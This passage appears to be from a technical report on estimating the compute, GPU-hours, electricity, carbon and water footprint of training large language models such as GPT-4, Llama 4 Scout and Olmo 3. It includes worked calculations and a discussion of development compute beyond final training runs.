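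Leaked figures are harder still to interpret. Palazzolo's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, in The Information, reported that xAI's MFU was around 11%, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low and said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to pass 40%. The article attributes the low utilisation to researchers pausing between bursts of training to study results. That suggests the figure is an average over many jobs and idle periods, rather than the speed of a single job while it runs. If so, 11% is much less remarkable, since Beam's whole run comes out at 13%.

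Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, compared the leaked figure with 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's. Meta's figure matches the best stage of Llama 3's pre-training in 2024, and Google's matches PaLM's training in 2022. They are therefore probably old results for single runs, and they don't show how either company uses its fleet today.

Outsiders have supplied utilisation values for some older models. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculated 49% for Meta's first LLaMA 65B from Meta's published training speed of 380 tokens per second on each A100, Nvidia's 2020 accelerator. Falk and colleagues quote 19.6% for GPT-3 and about 35% for GPT-4, but OpenAI published neither value, and the GPT-4 one is based on a leak.

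| Run | Chip | MFU | First source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nvidia V100 | 19.6% | Not OpenAI; quoted by Falk and colleagues | Pre-training |
| PaLM 540B | Google TPU v4 | 46.2% | Google's 2022 paper on PaLM | Training |
| LLaMA 65B | Nvidia A100 | 49% | Outside calculation from Meta's published speed | Steady speed |
| GPT-4 | Nvidia A100 | About 35% | **Leak** | Unknown |
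| ByteDance 175B test model | Nvidia, A100 generation | 55.2% | Jiang and colleagues | Benchmark |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Each stage of pre-training |
| Deep Ignorance models | Nvidia H100 | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* | Average speed across runs |
| Mecellem models | Nvidia H100 | 19–21% | *Mecellem Models* | Median, pauses removed |
| EngGPT2 | Nvidia A100 | 21% | *EngGPT2* | Average |
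| Apertus 1.5 8B | Nvidia GH200 | 27–30% | *Apertus 1.5* | Sustained speed |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Nvidia GH200 | 20–33% | *Apertus 1.5* | Sustained speed |
| Beam | Nvidia GB300 | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Steady speed; about 13% for the whole run |
| xAI | Nvidia, various | About 11% | **Leak** | Unclear |

### GPT-4 as a worked example

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figures, so Falk and colleagues adopt a scenario from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It has 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which make 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The A100's BF16 peak is 312 trillion FLOPs per second:

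1.73 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 3,600) = 15.4 million GPU-hours at peak speed

Dividing by the MFU gives about 77 million GPU-hours at 20%, 44 million at 35% and 31 million at 50%.

Leaked reports also describe the run as using 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million GPU-hours. With the scenario's training compute, those hours imply an MFU of 26–29%, below the leaked 35%. For both the hours and the 35% to be right, the training compute would have to be about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 30% more than in the scenario. No public information shows which of the three numbers is inaccurate. All of them come from unofficial accounts that may share a source, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence.

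The GPU-hours are still useful for ruling out some guesses at GPT-4's design. Falk and colleagues list other guesses, with between 17 and 440 billion active parameters. At 57 million GPU-hours, a design with 440 billion would need an MFU of 54%, close to ByteDance's benchmark record. A design like DeepSeek-V3's, with 37 billion, would imply an MFU below 5%, which is hard to believe for OpenAI's most important run.

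### Disclosed hours replace the guess

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much uncertainty a published GPU-hour figure can remove. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. DeepSeek trained the model on the H800, which has the same peak as the H100. Assuming an MFU of 20–50%, an outsider would have estimated between 1.8 and 4.6 million GPU-hours for pre-training. DeepSeek disclosed 2.664 million, which makes the estimate unnecessary and implies an MFU of about 35% of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek trained partly in an eight-bit format with twice that peak, against which the MFU was 17%.

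If a developer counts the time its chips were reserved, the hours it discloses also include some waste that a steady-state MFU leaves out, such as restarts and repeated work. Reflection's 21.9 days, for example, include 1.7 days when the cluster was doing something else.

Once the GPU-hours are known, the one remaining use of MFU is to estimate training compute from them. The EngGPT2 team did this to classify its model under the EU's AI Act, multiplying the GPU-hours of most training phases by the A100's peak throughput and the measured MFU. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, MFU varied widely but stayed well below 10%. The usual formula is a poor guide to that stage, especially to reinforcement learning, where chips can sit idle while they wait for other parts of the system.

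### Estimating hundreds of models at once

Morand and colleagues applied both routes to the 897 models then in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They preferred to multiply the length of the run by the number of accelerators, but the database had both figures for only 131 models (15%). For another 103, they divided training compute by the chip's peak speed and by a utilisation of 0.27. Together the two routes covered 26% of the database.

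They obtained the 27% from 119 models for which they could calculate GPU-hours in both ways. They dropped 19 where the ratio came out above 100% or below 10%, often because the compute included an earlier base model that the hours left out, and fitted a line to the other 100. The fit explains 98% of the variation, but it is less precise than that suggests, because the models differ in size by many orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two hardly shows on that scale. The filter also excludes runs that really are very slow. For example, it would have dropped the stage in which Reflection taught Beam to handle long texts, which had a median MFU of 7.7%.

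The 27% is lower than most of the values that developers report, as expected from a comparison with elapsed time. Its accuracy also depends on the durations used. Morand and colleagues treat duration as the more reliable route, and it generally is, but their GPT-4 figure relies on a leak. The 57 million GPU-hours they take from the database equal exactly 25,000 chips running for 95 days, the midpoint of the leaked range.

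Morand and colleagues also recalculated their estimates with utilisation ratios of 20% and 35%. For a single model without duration data, the lower ratio lengthens the estimated time by 35% and the higher one shortens it by 23%. The average changes are smaller because the estimates for 56% of the models don't depend on the ratio. The paper reports an average increase of 10.2% at the lower ratio and an average decrease of 16.5% at the higher. These two averages appear to be swapped, since simple arithmetic gives an increase of about 15% and a decrease of about 10%, but the effect is modest either way.

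Error in the assumed utilisation ratio is too small to threaten Morand and colleagues' main finding that energy use, carbon footprint and metal depletion per training run all grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became far more efficient over that period, but developers appear to have used the gains to train larger models. The carbon footprint still rose when Morand and colleagues simulated electricity that became 25% cleaner every year from 2019. Because they use a single ratio for every model, changing it moves all the affected estimates up or down together and barely alters the growth rate. If newer chips do reach lower MFUs, as seems possible from Beam's results, a constant 27% would understate the recent growth.

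The method's estimates for single models do not always match published ones. For GPT-4, it gives 32.8 gigawatt-hours, 15,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent and 300 kilograms of antimony-equivalent. The carbon figure is close to an earlier outside estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, although that estimate excluded hardware manufacturing. For BLOOM, the method gives 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80. Morand and colleagues attribute the gap to their assumptions about where the model was trained and what electricity it used.

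## From hardware time to electricity, carbon and water

Morand and colleagues converted GPT-4's GPU-hours to 32.8 gigawatt-hours by assuming that every accelerator drew its full rated power for the whole run. Most outside estimates start from the same assumption, because a chip's rated power is public and its actual draw usually isn't.

Olmo 3 is one of the few models with a published value for every step from hours to electricity, carbon and water. Morrison and colleagues report about 1.05 million GPU-hours for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter version, and their energy figures imply that each H100 drew about 650 watts. With their server overhead of 1.74, their PUE of 1.2 and the rates for the Texas site, the calculation runs:

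1.05 million GPU-hours × 0.65 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 1.42 million kWh

1.42 million kWh × 0.332 kg of CO₂ per kWh ≈ 470 tonnes

1.42 million kWh × 1.29 litres per kWh ≈ 1,830 cubic metres of water

The water line has a single term because this site evaporates no water for cooling. Every factor multiplies the result, so a 10% error in any factor causes a 10% error in every result calculated from it. The table gives errors for one factor at a time.

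| Factor | Who holds it | Usual default | Error if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power per chip | Developer or operator | Rated power | About 8% too high for H100 pre-training, up to 25% for chips with a power cap |
| Server and network overhead | Operator | None, or 1.74 | About 40% too low if left out |
| PUE | Operator | An average of 1.1 to 1.6 | Up to 46% too high for the most efficient sites |
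| Carbon intensity | Electricity supplier | National average | Up to 16-fold if the country is wrong |
| Water per kWh | Operator and electricity supplier | Regional or industry average | Can be many-fold |

### Rated power and measured power

The H100 is rated at 700 watts. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight chips make up 5.6. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A stress test that loaded every GPU and CPU at once drew only 8.43 kilowatts, so the training run was close to the most the server would draw in practice.

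Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined these readings with public benchmark runs on up to 64 similar servers. No run averaged more than 76% of the server's rated power. They then tested the two shortcuts that outsiders use to estimate a run's energy use. Multiplying the run's duration by the server's rated power gave estimates that were too high, with an average error of 37%. Multiplying the duration by the GPUs' rated power gave an average error of 27%, usually too low, because that method ignores the rest of the server.

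Chips run much nearer their rated power than servers do. Olmo 3's 650 watts per chip is 93% of the H100's 700-watt rating, so the rating is a reasonable estimate for ordinary pre-training on H100s. It is a poor estimate for reinforcement learning, a post-training stage in which the model learns from its own graded answers. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips generating the answers drew about 600 watts, while those updating the model were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts. Using rated power would overstate the electricity used by the updating chips three- to fivefold.

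Newer chips bring a different problem, because operators often set their power limit below the rating. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, each rated at up to 1,200 watts. The site's power supply is fixed, so Meta wanted the most computing per watt. Lowering the limit to 1,000 watts slowed a chip by about 5% and cut its power by 17%, which left room for more chips. Meta planned for 960 watts and raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the finished cluster. An outsider using the 1,200-watt rating would therefore overstate even the chips' maximum draw by 18% to 25%, and a typical model card would not reveal the limit.

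Measured figures can be inaccurate too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an error of about ±5% for the power sensor built into Nvidia's chips. Meta's engineers compared the readings from their racks' power supplies with an oscilloscope and found that the power supplies consistently read too high. They now use the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matches the more accurate meters upstream. A developer that publishes measured energy should therefore say where the meter was.

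### Why power does not fall in proportion to MFU

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* tested how power varies with MFU in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. On Nvidia's A100, the smallest batches gave an MFU of 0.4% and a draw of 189 watts, and the largest gave 28.1% and 307 watts, so MFU rose about seventyfold while power rose by about 60%. Across all six chips, MFU rose by a factor of 36 to 72 and power by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0.

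This is partly because a chip draws a lot of power even when it does no useful arithmetic. The idle Brookhaven server used 1.86 kilowatts, or about 230 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the processors and fans. Moving numbers in and out of memory also takes power, so a chip slowed by its memory can draw a lot of power while its MFU is close to zero.

Large clusters also draw power for a reason that single-chip tests can't show. Thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, and the sudden drops and surges in power can damage electrical equipment or disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program Meta uses to fill the pauses with dummy arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 watts per chip by itself. The program slows training by less than 3%, but it uses electricity on calculations whose only purpose is to keep the power steady.

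Under ordinary training conditions, power rises roughly linearly with MFU from a baseline well above zero, at a rate that depends on the chip. In the tests, each percentage point of MFU added 4.49 watts on the A100 and 1.21 on AMD's MI210. A single linear fit for each chip predicted power with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%, and separate fits for each number format and batch size cut that to about 1%. Anyone with the hardware can calibrate such a fit, but outsiders estimating an old run rarely know its batch size per chip, so they are better off using rated power or a measurement from a similar run.

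### The rest of the server, and the building

Morrison and colleagues use Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, which is derived from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems at peak operation. A full server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, and switches, management machines and other equipment outside the servers add 14% to that. These figures are not measurements, and they are for a different system than the H100.

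We can check the 1.53 factor against the Brookhaven server, which drew 990 watts per GPU. Multiplying Olmo 3's measured 650 watts by 1.53 gives 995 watts. The match is partly luck, since the two numbers come from different machines, but it suggests the factor carries over well when applied to measured chip power. Applying it to the rated 700 watts gives 1,071 watts, which is 8% too high. The 14% for switches and other equipment has no comparable check.

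Estimates of PUE vary more. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, give 2023 averages of 1.58 worldwide and 1.6 in the EU, which include many small and old buildings. Uptime Institute (2025), which surveys the industry, assumes 1.3 for generative AI because most of it runs in recent facilities, and Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, cites 1.08 for Google's American sites. Using the world average for a training run at one of those Google sites would overstate the run's electricity use by 46%. The operator knows the right value, but outsiders can't look it up, even where it is published, unless they know which building the developer used.

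Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4, but this is a peak value, for when the site is working hardest. Estimating the energy use of a training run that lasts several months requires the average. PUE also counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment. If an operator replaces them with liquid cooling, the computing load falls and the building's pumps take over some of the cooling, so PUE can get worse while total electricity use goes down. Anyone who applies both an overhead factor and a PUE has to check that exactly one of them includes the fans.

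The combined overhead can be checked against the share of a site's electricity that reaches the GPUs. Ritchie (2025), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts this share at 50% to 60% in the largest companies' data centres, which implies an overhead of 1.7 to 2.0. Morrison and colleagues' factors, 1.74 × 1.2, give 2.09, slightly above that range. Epoch AI multiplies chips' power ratings by 2.5 to estimate the power needed to run all the AI chips sold. That multiplier is reasonable for working out how much generating capacity the world must build, but too high for the energy a particular run consumed.

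### Llama 4 Scout's 3,500 megawatt-hours

Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for pre-training Llama 4 Scout, the top of their range for language models. The model's card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), gives no energy total, only the 5.0 million GPU-hours and 700 watts per GPU used to calculate that figure.

The hours cover pre-training only. Meta says it also fine-tuned, compressed and evaluated the model on its own infrastructure, but gives no hours for that work or for experiments before the final run. The 3,500 figure also leaves out the processors, memory, fans and switches around the GPUs, and probably the building. The 700 watts is the H100's rating with nothing added, although Meta describes it as the chip's peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", which suggests that it applied a PUE.

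Adding the missing equipment and the building gives:

5.0 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 7,300 MWh

This is more than double the figure in circulation. It is also probably too high, because it applies the overhead to rated power. Three alternatives use measurements from other H100 runs:

| Basis for the estimate | Power per GPU before PUE | Total for Scout at a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
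| Rated power × 1.74 | 1,218 W | 7,300 MWh |
| Olmo 3's measured chip power × 1.74 | 1,131 W | 6,800 MWh |
| Brookhaven server × 1.14 for other equipment | 1,129 W | 6,800 MWh |
| GPT-3 benchmark on 64 servers, network included | 959 W | 5,800 MWh |

The overstatement is therefore between 8% and 27%. The low energy estimate comes from a benchmark that lasted less than an hour and left out the storage and support machines a real run needs, so an answer near 6,800 seems more likely. Meta's planning figures are consistent with this. Ardestani and colleagues report a budget of 17.7 kilowatts for a rack of 16 H100s, or about 1,110 watts per chip. The network adds roughly 80 watts, and storage and other support servers bring the total to about 1,300. Applying 1.74 to rated power gives 1,218 watts, which is close to what an engineer would reserve for the chip and more than it would normally use.

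Meta's buildings may also have a PUE below 1.2. For the GB200 cluster, the company planned 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical load for every 2.7 megawatts of computing, a ratio of total to computing power of about 1.11, although cooling exceeded the plan for short periods in summer. At 1.11, the 6,800 would fall to 6,300. Even the lowest of these estimates is at least 50% above 3,500, so leaving out the overhead causes a much larger error than choosing a slightly wrong value for it.

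Multiplying 700 watts by the MFU would have given a worse estimate than either. Scout has 17 billion active parameters and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and an MFU of about 23%. The result would have been 160 watts per chip, less than the Brookhaven server drew per GPU when idle.

### Two emissions figures for one run

Meta's two figures for Scout, 1,354 tonnes location-based and zero market-based, are for the same electricity. If the run actually used 6,800 megawatt-hours at the same grid intensity, the location-based figure would be about 2,600 tonnes and the market-based figure would still be zero.

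Supporters of market-based reporting point out that a long contract with a new wind or solar farm can get it built. A company gets no credit for this in location-based figures, which also poorly describe a site with a direct line to a power station.

The argument against counting clean-power contracts is that they may change very little. A company can buy certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway, or count solar power bought at noon against chips that run all night. Yet the contracts greatly affect the published numbers. Newkirk and colleagues cite the assessment of Google's TPUs, in which operating the chips accounts for 90% of lifetime emissions, or 70% once the company's clean-power contracts are counted. For the share to drop that far, the contracts must have cut reported operating emissions by about three quarters.

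The location-based figure is better for comparing training runs. Maverick, the other Llama 4 model, took less than half of Scout's GPU-hours, and its market-based emissions are also zero. A run a hundred times as long would also be reported as zero, because the market-based figure reflects Meta's electricity purchasing, not the model. The market-based figure belongs in a company's annual accounts, where a reader can judge the contracts as a whole. A model card can reasonably include both figures, as Meta's does, but the kilowatt-hours and the location would be more useful, since anyone could then work out emissions by whichever method they prefer.

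Location-based figures also depend on which grid emission factor is used. Newkirk and colleagues consider a hypothetical run in Iowa, in which 20,000 H100s train for 90 days and use 49 gigawatt-hours. The regional average of 428 kilograms per megawatt-hour gives about 21,000 tonnes of emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency also publishes a "non-baseload" rate for power stations that adjust their output as demand changes. For Iowa it is 806 kilograms, which gives about 39,500 tonnes. The average assigns a data centre its share of the grid's total emissions, while the non-baseload rate is closer to the emissions added when a large new customer connects. Using the servers' rated power instead of a realistic draw would add about 8,100 tonnes, so the choice of emission factor matters more in this example than the error in power.

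Assessments usually use a national average when the developer hasn't named the site. The US average is probably a little low for AI, because AI's reliance on natural gas makes its electricity slightly dirtier than the country's as a whole, according to Epoch AI. Some data centres also burn gas in their own turbines. The GHG Protocol counts those emissions as direct, so neither figure for purchased electricity includes them.

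### Water on site and off site

Off-site water use depends on the type of power station. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water to condense their steam, and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water by evaporation from their surface. Wind turbines and solar panels need hardly any water.

Morrison and colleagues multiply total electricity by both the on-site and the off-site water rates, but the on-site rate, WUE, is defined per unit of computing electricity alone. This makes no difference for Olmo 3, where the on-site rate is zero. For a site with cooling towers and a PUE of 1.2, the same formula would overstate on-site water use by 20%.

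Outsiders usually take an average for each rate, which can be badly wrong because cooling systems and grids vary so much. If Scout's 6,800 megawatt-hours had gone through a building like Olmo 3's, with closed-loop cooling and 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour off site, the run would have consumed about 8,800 cubic metres of water. The same chips, software and hours would have consumed about 17,300 with evaporative cooling at 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, an assumed but plausible rate, and about 700 with closed-loop cooling and a grid of mostly wind and solar, at perhaps 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour.

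Morrison and colleagues conclude that policy on AI's water use should concentrate on cooling systems and power stations rather than on workloads. The example mostly supports them, although a shorter run would save water at any of the three sites. The choice of cooling system also involves a trade-off, because cooling without evaporation generally takes more electricity. If it raised the PUE from 1.1 to 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing would save 1.5 litres in the cooling towers but consume an extra 0.13 litres at the power stations, at Olmo 3's off-site rate. The run would use much less water, but its electricity use would rise by 9% and its location-based emissions would rise with it.

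## Computing that happens outside the final training run

The estimate of 6,800 megawatt-hours for Llama 4 Scout covers only the pre-training run, and the 32.8 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4 also cover a single run. Developers use their chips for much other work while building a model, but few publish anything about it. For Olmo 3, the only recent model family with full accounts, this other work took more than four times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

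### The stages of building a model

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to choose the settings and data mixture and to predict how a larger model will perform. They then discard most of the small models. Pretraining, the long stage of next-token prediction, uses trillions of tokens of text (about 6 trillion for each size of Olmo 3). Mid-training continues this on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text, and a further stage adapts the model to long documents.

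Post-training follows the final training run. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers, in preference optimisation it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and in reinforcement learning it learns from its own graded answers. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI notes that their training typically combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Other models often generate the examples and problems, which also occupies chips.

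Developers that publish computing hours or emissions usually count only pretraining, as Meta did for Llama 4 and Google for Gemma. DeepSeek's total for V3 also includes post-training, which took 0.2% of the hours, but excludes experiments.

### The Olmo 3 accounts

Morrison and colleagues' May 2026 study covers every stage of Olmo 3. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each size comes in an instruction-following version (Instruct) and a reasoning version (Think). The researchers took sub-second power readings using the method of their earlier study, in which they logged one server throughout each run and multiplied its readings by the number of servers. This method assumes that all the servers behaved alike. They then applied the overhead factors for the server and the building.

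| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training, data mixing and long documents | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
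| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude the generation of synthetic data, which the institute did on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips. That work took another 4.87 million hours, counting each AMD chip's two processor dies as separate GPUs, at an estimated 200 watts per die. An hour on those chips isn't comparable with an hour on an H100. The study's total of about 12.3 gigawatt-hours included roughly 1.9 for the final runs, 8.3 for development and 2.0 for synthetic data. Emissions came to 4,251 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, of which 172 were from making the hardware, and water consumption came to 15,887 cubic metres.

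The figure for synthetic data is rougher than the others. Using the Texas site's overhead, carbon intensity and water rate reproduces it exactly, but Frontier is in Tennessee.

The multiplier also depends on how synthetic data is counted. Morrison and colleagues conclude that reporting only the final runs understates the impact about fivefold, which is right if synthetic data is ignored. If generating that data counts as work outside the final runs, the whole project used 6.3 times as much electricity as the final runs. If it counts as part of producing the finished models, the project used 3.1 times as much as the final runs and data generation combined.

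### What reasoning adds

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used for Instruct. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the difference. Generating Think's practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, used 87% of the energy of its separate post-training.

The long answers also explain why the chips that update the model were idle about 75% of the time. A few very long answers could hold up a whole batch, so adding more chips to generate answers would not have fully solved the problem. If the experimental runs were like the final ones, the institute's chips for updating the model were idle for about 377,000 GPU-hours, or 4.5% of the 8.34 million.

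The ratio of 17 applies to the larger models. For the 7-billion-parameter models it is only 1.8. The ratio also excludes a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both versions share, and counting that round for both would cut the larger models' ratio to about four. When all shared stages are included, the final runs behind the larger Think model used only 6% more electricity than those behind Instruct, because pretraining is so much larger than the later stages.

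### A steeper rise than the group reports

Morrison and colleagues describe the 82% as an increase from about 50% of total compute in their earlier work. That work, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. Development there used 459 megawatt-hours, half as much as the 913 used by the final runs. It accounted for a third of the total energy and 41% of the GPU-hours.

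Development's share of the energy starts low partly because of how the models were classified. The 913 megawatt-hours include 84 for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. If those models had been counted as development, its share would have been 40%.

According to the 2026 study, the share rose because the pipeline gained more stages, each with its own experiments. The table only partly supports this explanation. Pretraining alone has a development share of 68.5%, and pretraining and mid-training together reach 79%. Fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, the stages that changed most with reasoning models, add only about three percentage points.

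The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable either. The later study reports about eight times the emissions of the earlier one, but the earlier one counted only the GPUs in each server. Without that change in method, the later study's emissions from electricity would be about five times the earlier one's.

### Inferring the share from company accounts

No commercial developer has published accounts like Olmo 3's, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used spending figures instead. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's training compute into GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. They assumed that the companies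 paid for the work about three months before each release. For OpenAI, they used their own earlier estimate for 2024.

Final training runs took 9.6% of spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Total spending was about $5 billion, $216 million and $141 million respectively, so a low share isn't limited to the richest companies.

The exact percentages are much less certain. The estimated cost of a final run depends on the assumed MFU, which Denain and Wu put at 15% to 35% for pretraining, a 2.3-fold range. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on the compute used for its video model, Hailuo 02, which they had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, the central estimate falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's spending figure covers only rented computing, so its actual research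 total may be higher.

Morrison and colleagues cite these results as independent support, since the 82% for Olmo 3 falls within the 77% to 90% range that the results imply. The agreement is encouraging, but the two methods measure different things. Company spending covers synthetic data, basic research, abandoned models and idle time, while the Olmo 3 percentage covers only the jobs behind one model family. Spending also includes research for later models, which lowers the final runs' share when a company is growing fast.

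The 2026 study adds that the gap would be even larger in FLOPs because experiments use chips less efficiently. But lower efficiency would make the gap smaller, because an experiment with a lower MFU performs fewer FLOPs for the same money. Development's share of the FLOPs is therefore smaller than its share of the spending.

More recent figures still don't separate final training runs from experiments. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing was split evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they allocate their computing.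 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the company's own estimates for one week, 6% for safety work and 12% for research carried out by AI.

### Can the fivefold multiplier be carried over?

The older evidence comes from BLOOM, which a large research collaboration trained in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) found that the final run used 433 of the project's 1,163 megawatt-hours, or 37%. It also cites Meta's OPT team, which put OPT's total footprint at roughly twice that of the final run.

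| Models or company | What was compared | Everything ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 study | Energy | 1.5 |
| OPT | Emissions, developers' estimate | About 2 |
| BLOOM | Energy | 2.7 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 4.4 |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | Energy | 5.3 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 10.4 |

The multiplier ranges from 1.5 to more than 10, and both 1.5 and 5.3 come from the same institute. Applying the extremes to DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours gives a range of 4 to 29 million. Five is a plausible value for a recent model with several post-training stages, but multiplying another developer's figure by five gives a guess rather than a corrected estimate. Outsiders do better to report the final-run figure unchanged, say that it excludes development, and give the range separately. Morrison and colleagues ask every company to publish its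 own multiplier, because that single number could settle the matter.

### Idle and reserved machines

A cluster uses electricity even when it isn't training anything. Luccioni and colleagues measured this on the part of France's Jean Zay supercomputer that trained BLOOM. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109. The idle cluster therefore drew 46% of the 200 kilowatts it used during training.

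"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" attributes 91 kilowatts of background power to the model for the length of the run, which adds 256,646 kilowatt-hours and 14.6 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. This probably overstates the total, because the paper counts the GPUs' idle draw twice, once in their full rated power and again in the power measured on unused servers. Multiplying the measured 200 kilowatts by the hours of the run gives about 564 megawatt-hours, compared with the paper's 690.

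The background power covers only the hours of the run, not the time servers sat idle between jobs, and the Olmo 3 accounts have no separate line for idle time. Company spending includes it, because a customer that reserves chips pays for them whether or not it uses them. Waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging may therefore explain some of the higher multipliers in the table.

An idle hour takes up as much of a chip's service life as a busy one but may use about a sixth of the electricity. In the 2025 study, an H100 drew more than 600 watts while training and just over 100 watts while the software saved its progress.

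### Dividing the total among several models

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which model each GPU-hour belongs to. The 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models share a base that took 1,515 megawatt-hours to train. If the whole base is counted for each model, the two add up to 3,133 megawatt-hours, although the institute used only 1,619. Splitting the base equally gives 856 for Think and 763 for Instruct. A third method reports the base separately and counts only post-training for each version, which gives 98 and 6. A company can use this method to estimate how much energy one more version would take, but it makes Instruct appear to have needed almost none.

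Experiments are harder to divide because many of them inform the whole family. Sharing Olmo 3's 8,300 megawatt-hours of development energy equally among the four models would give each about 2,080. Sharing it in proportion to the energy of the final runs, with each base model's energy split between its two versions, would give the 7-billion-parameter Instruct about 690 and the larger Think about 3,650. Both methods are valid because they add up to the right total, but in a table that mixes them, a model's rank will depend on which method was used.

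The same model can also be classed as either an experiment or a product. The BLOOM project released some of its intermediate models, including one with about a billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues count the 159 megawatt-hours used for models of that size as part of the work before the main run. If all of it belonged to the released model, the final runs' share of the project's energy use would rise from 37% to 51%. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base model's compute only once, which avoids one form of double counting.

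Other organisations do some of the computing behind a model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the FLOPs that went into developing each one. Among the techniques that took significant resources, the FLOPs required doubled every year. Where another group developed a technique, its experiments wouldn't appear in Meta's or DeepSeek's accounts. Synthetic data raises the same problem. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. The electricity for those answers would appear in Anthropic's accounts as serving customers.

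Companies would need better logs to apply any of these methods consistently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record the GPU-hours, type and model of every workload, so that outsiders can check whether the company has slowed its research. The same log would show which hours belong to a single model. For experiments that served several models, developers would still have to agree on a rule for dividing the hours.

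## What accelerators are made of, and what their makers disclose

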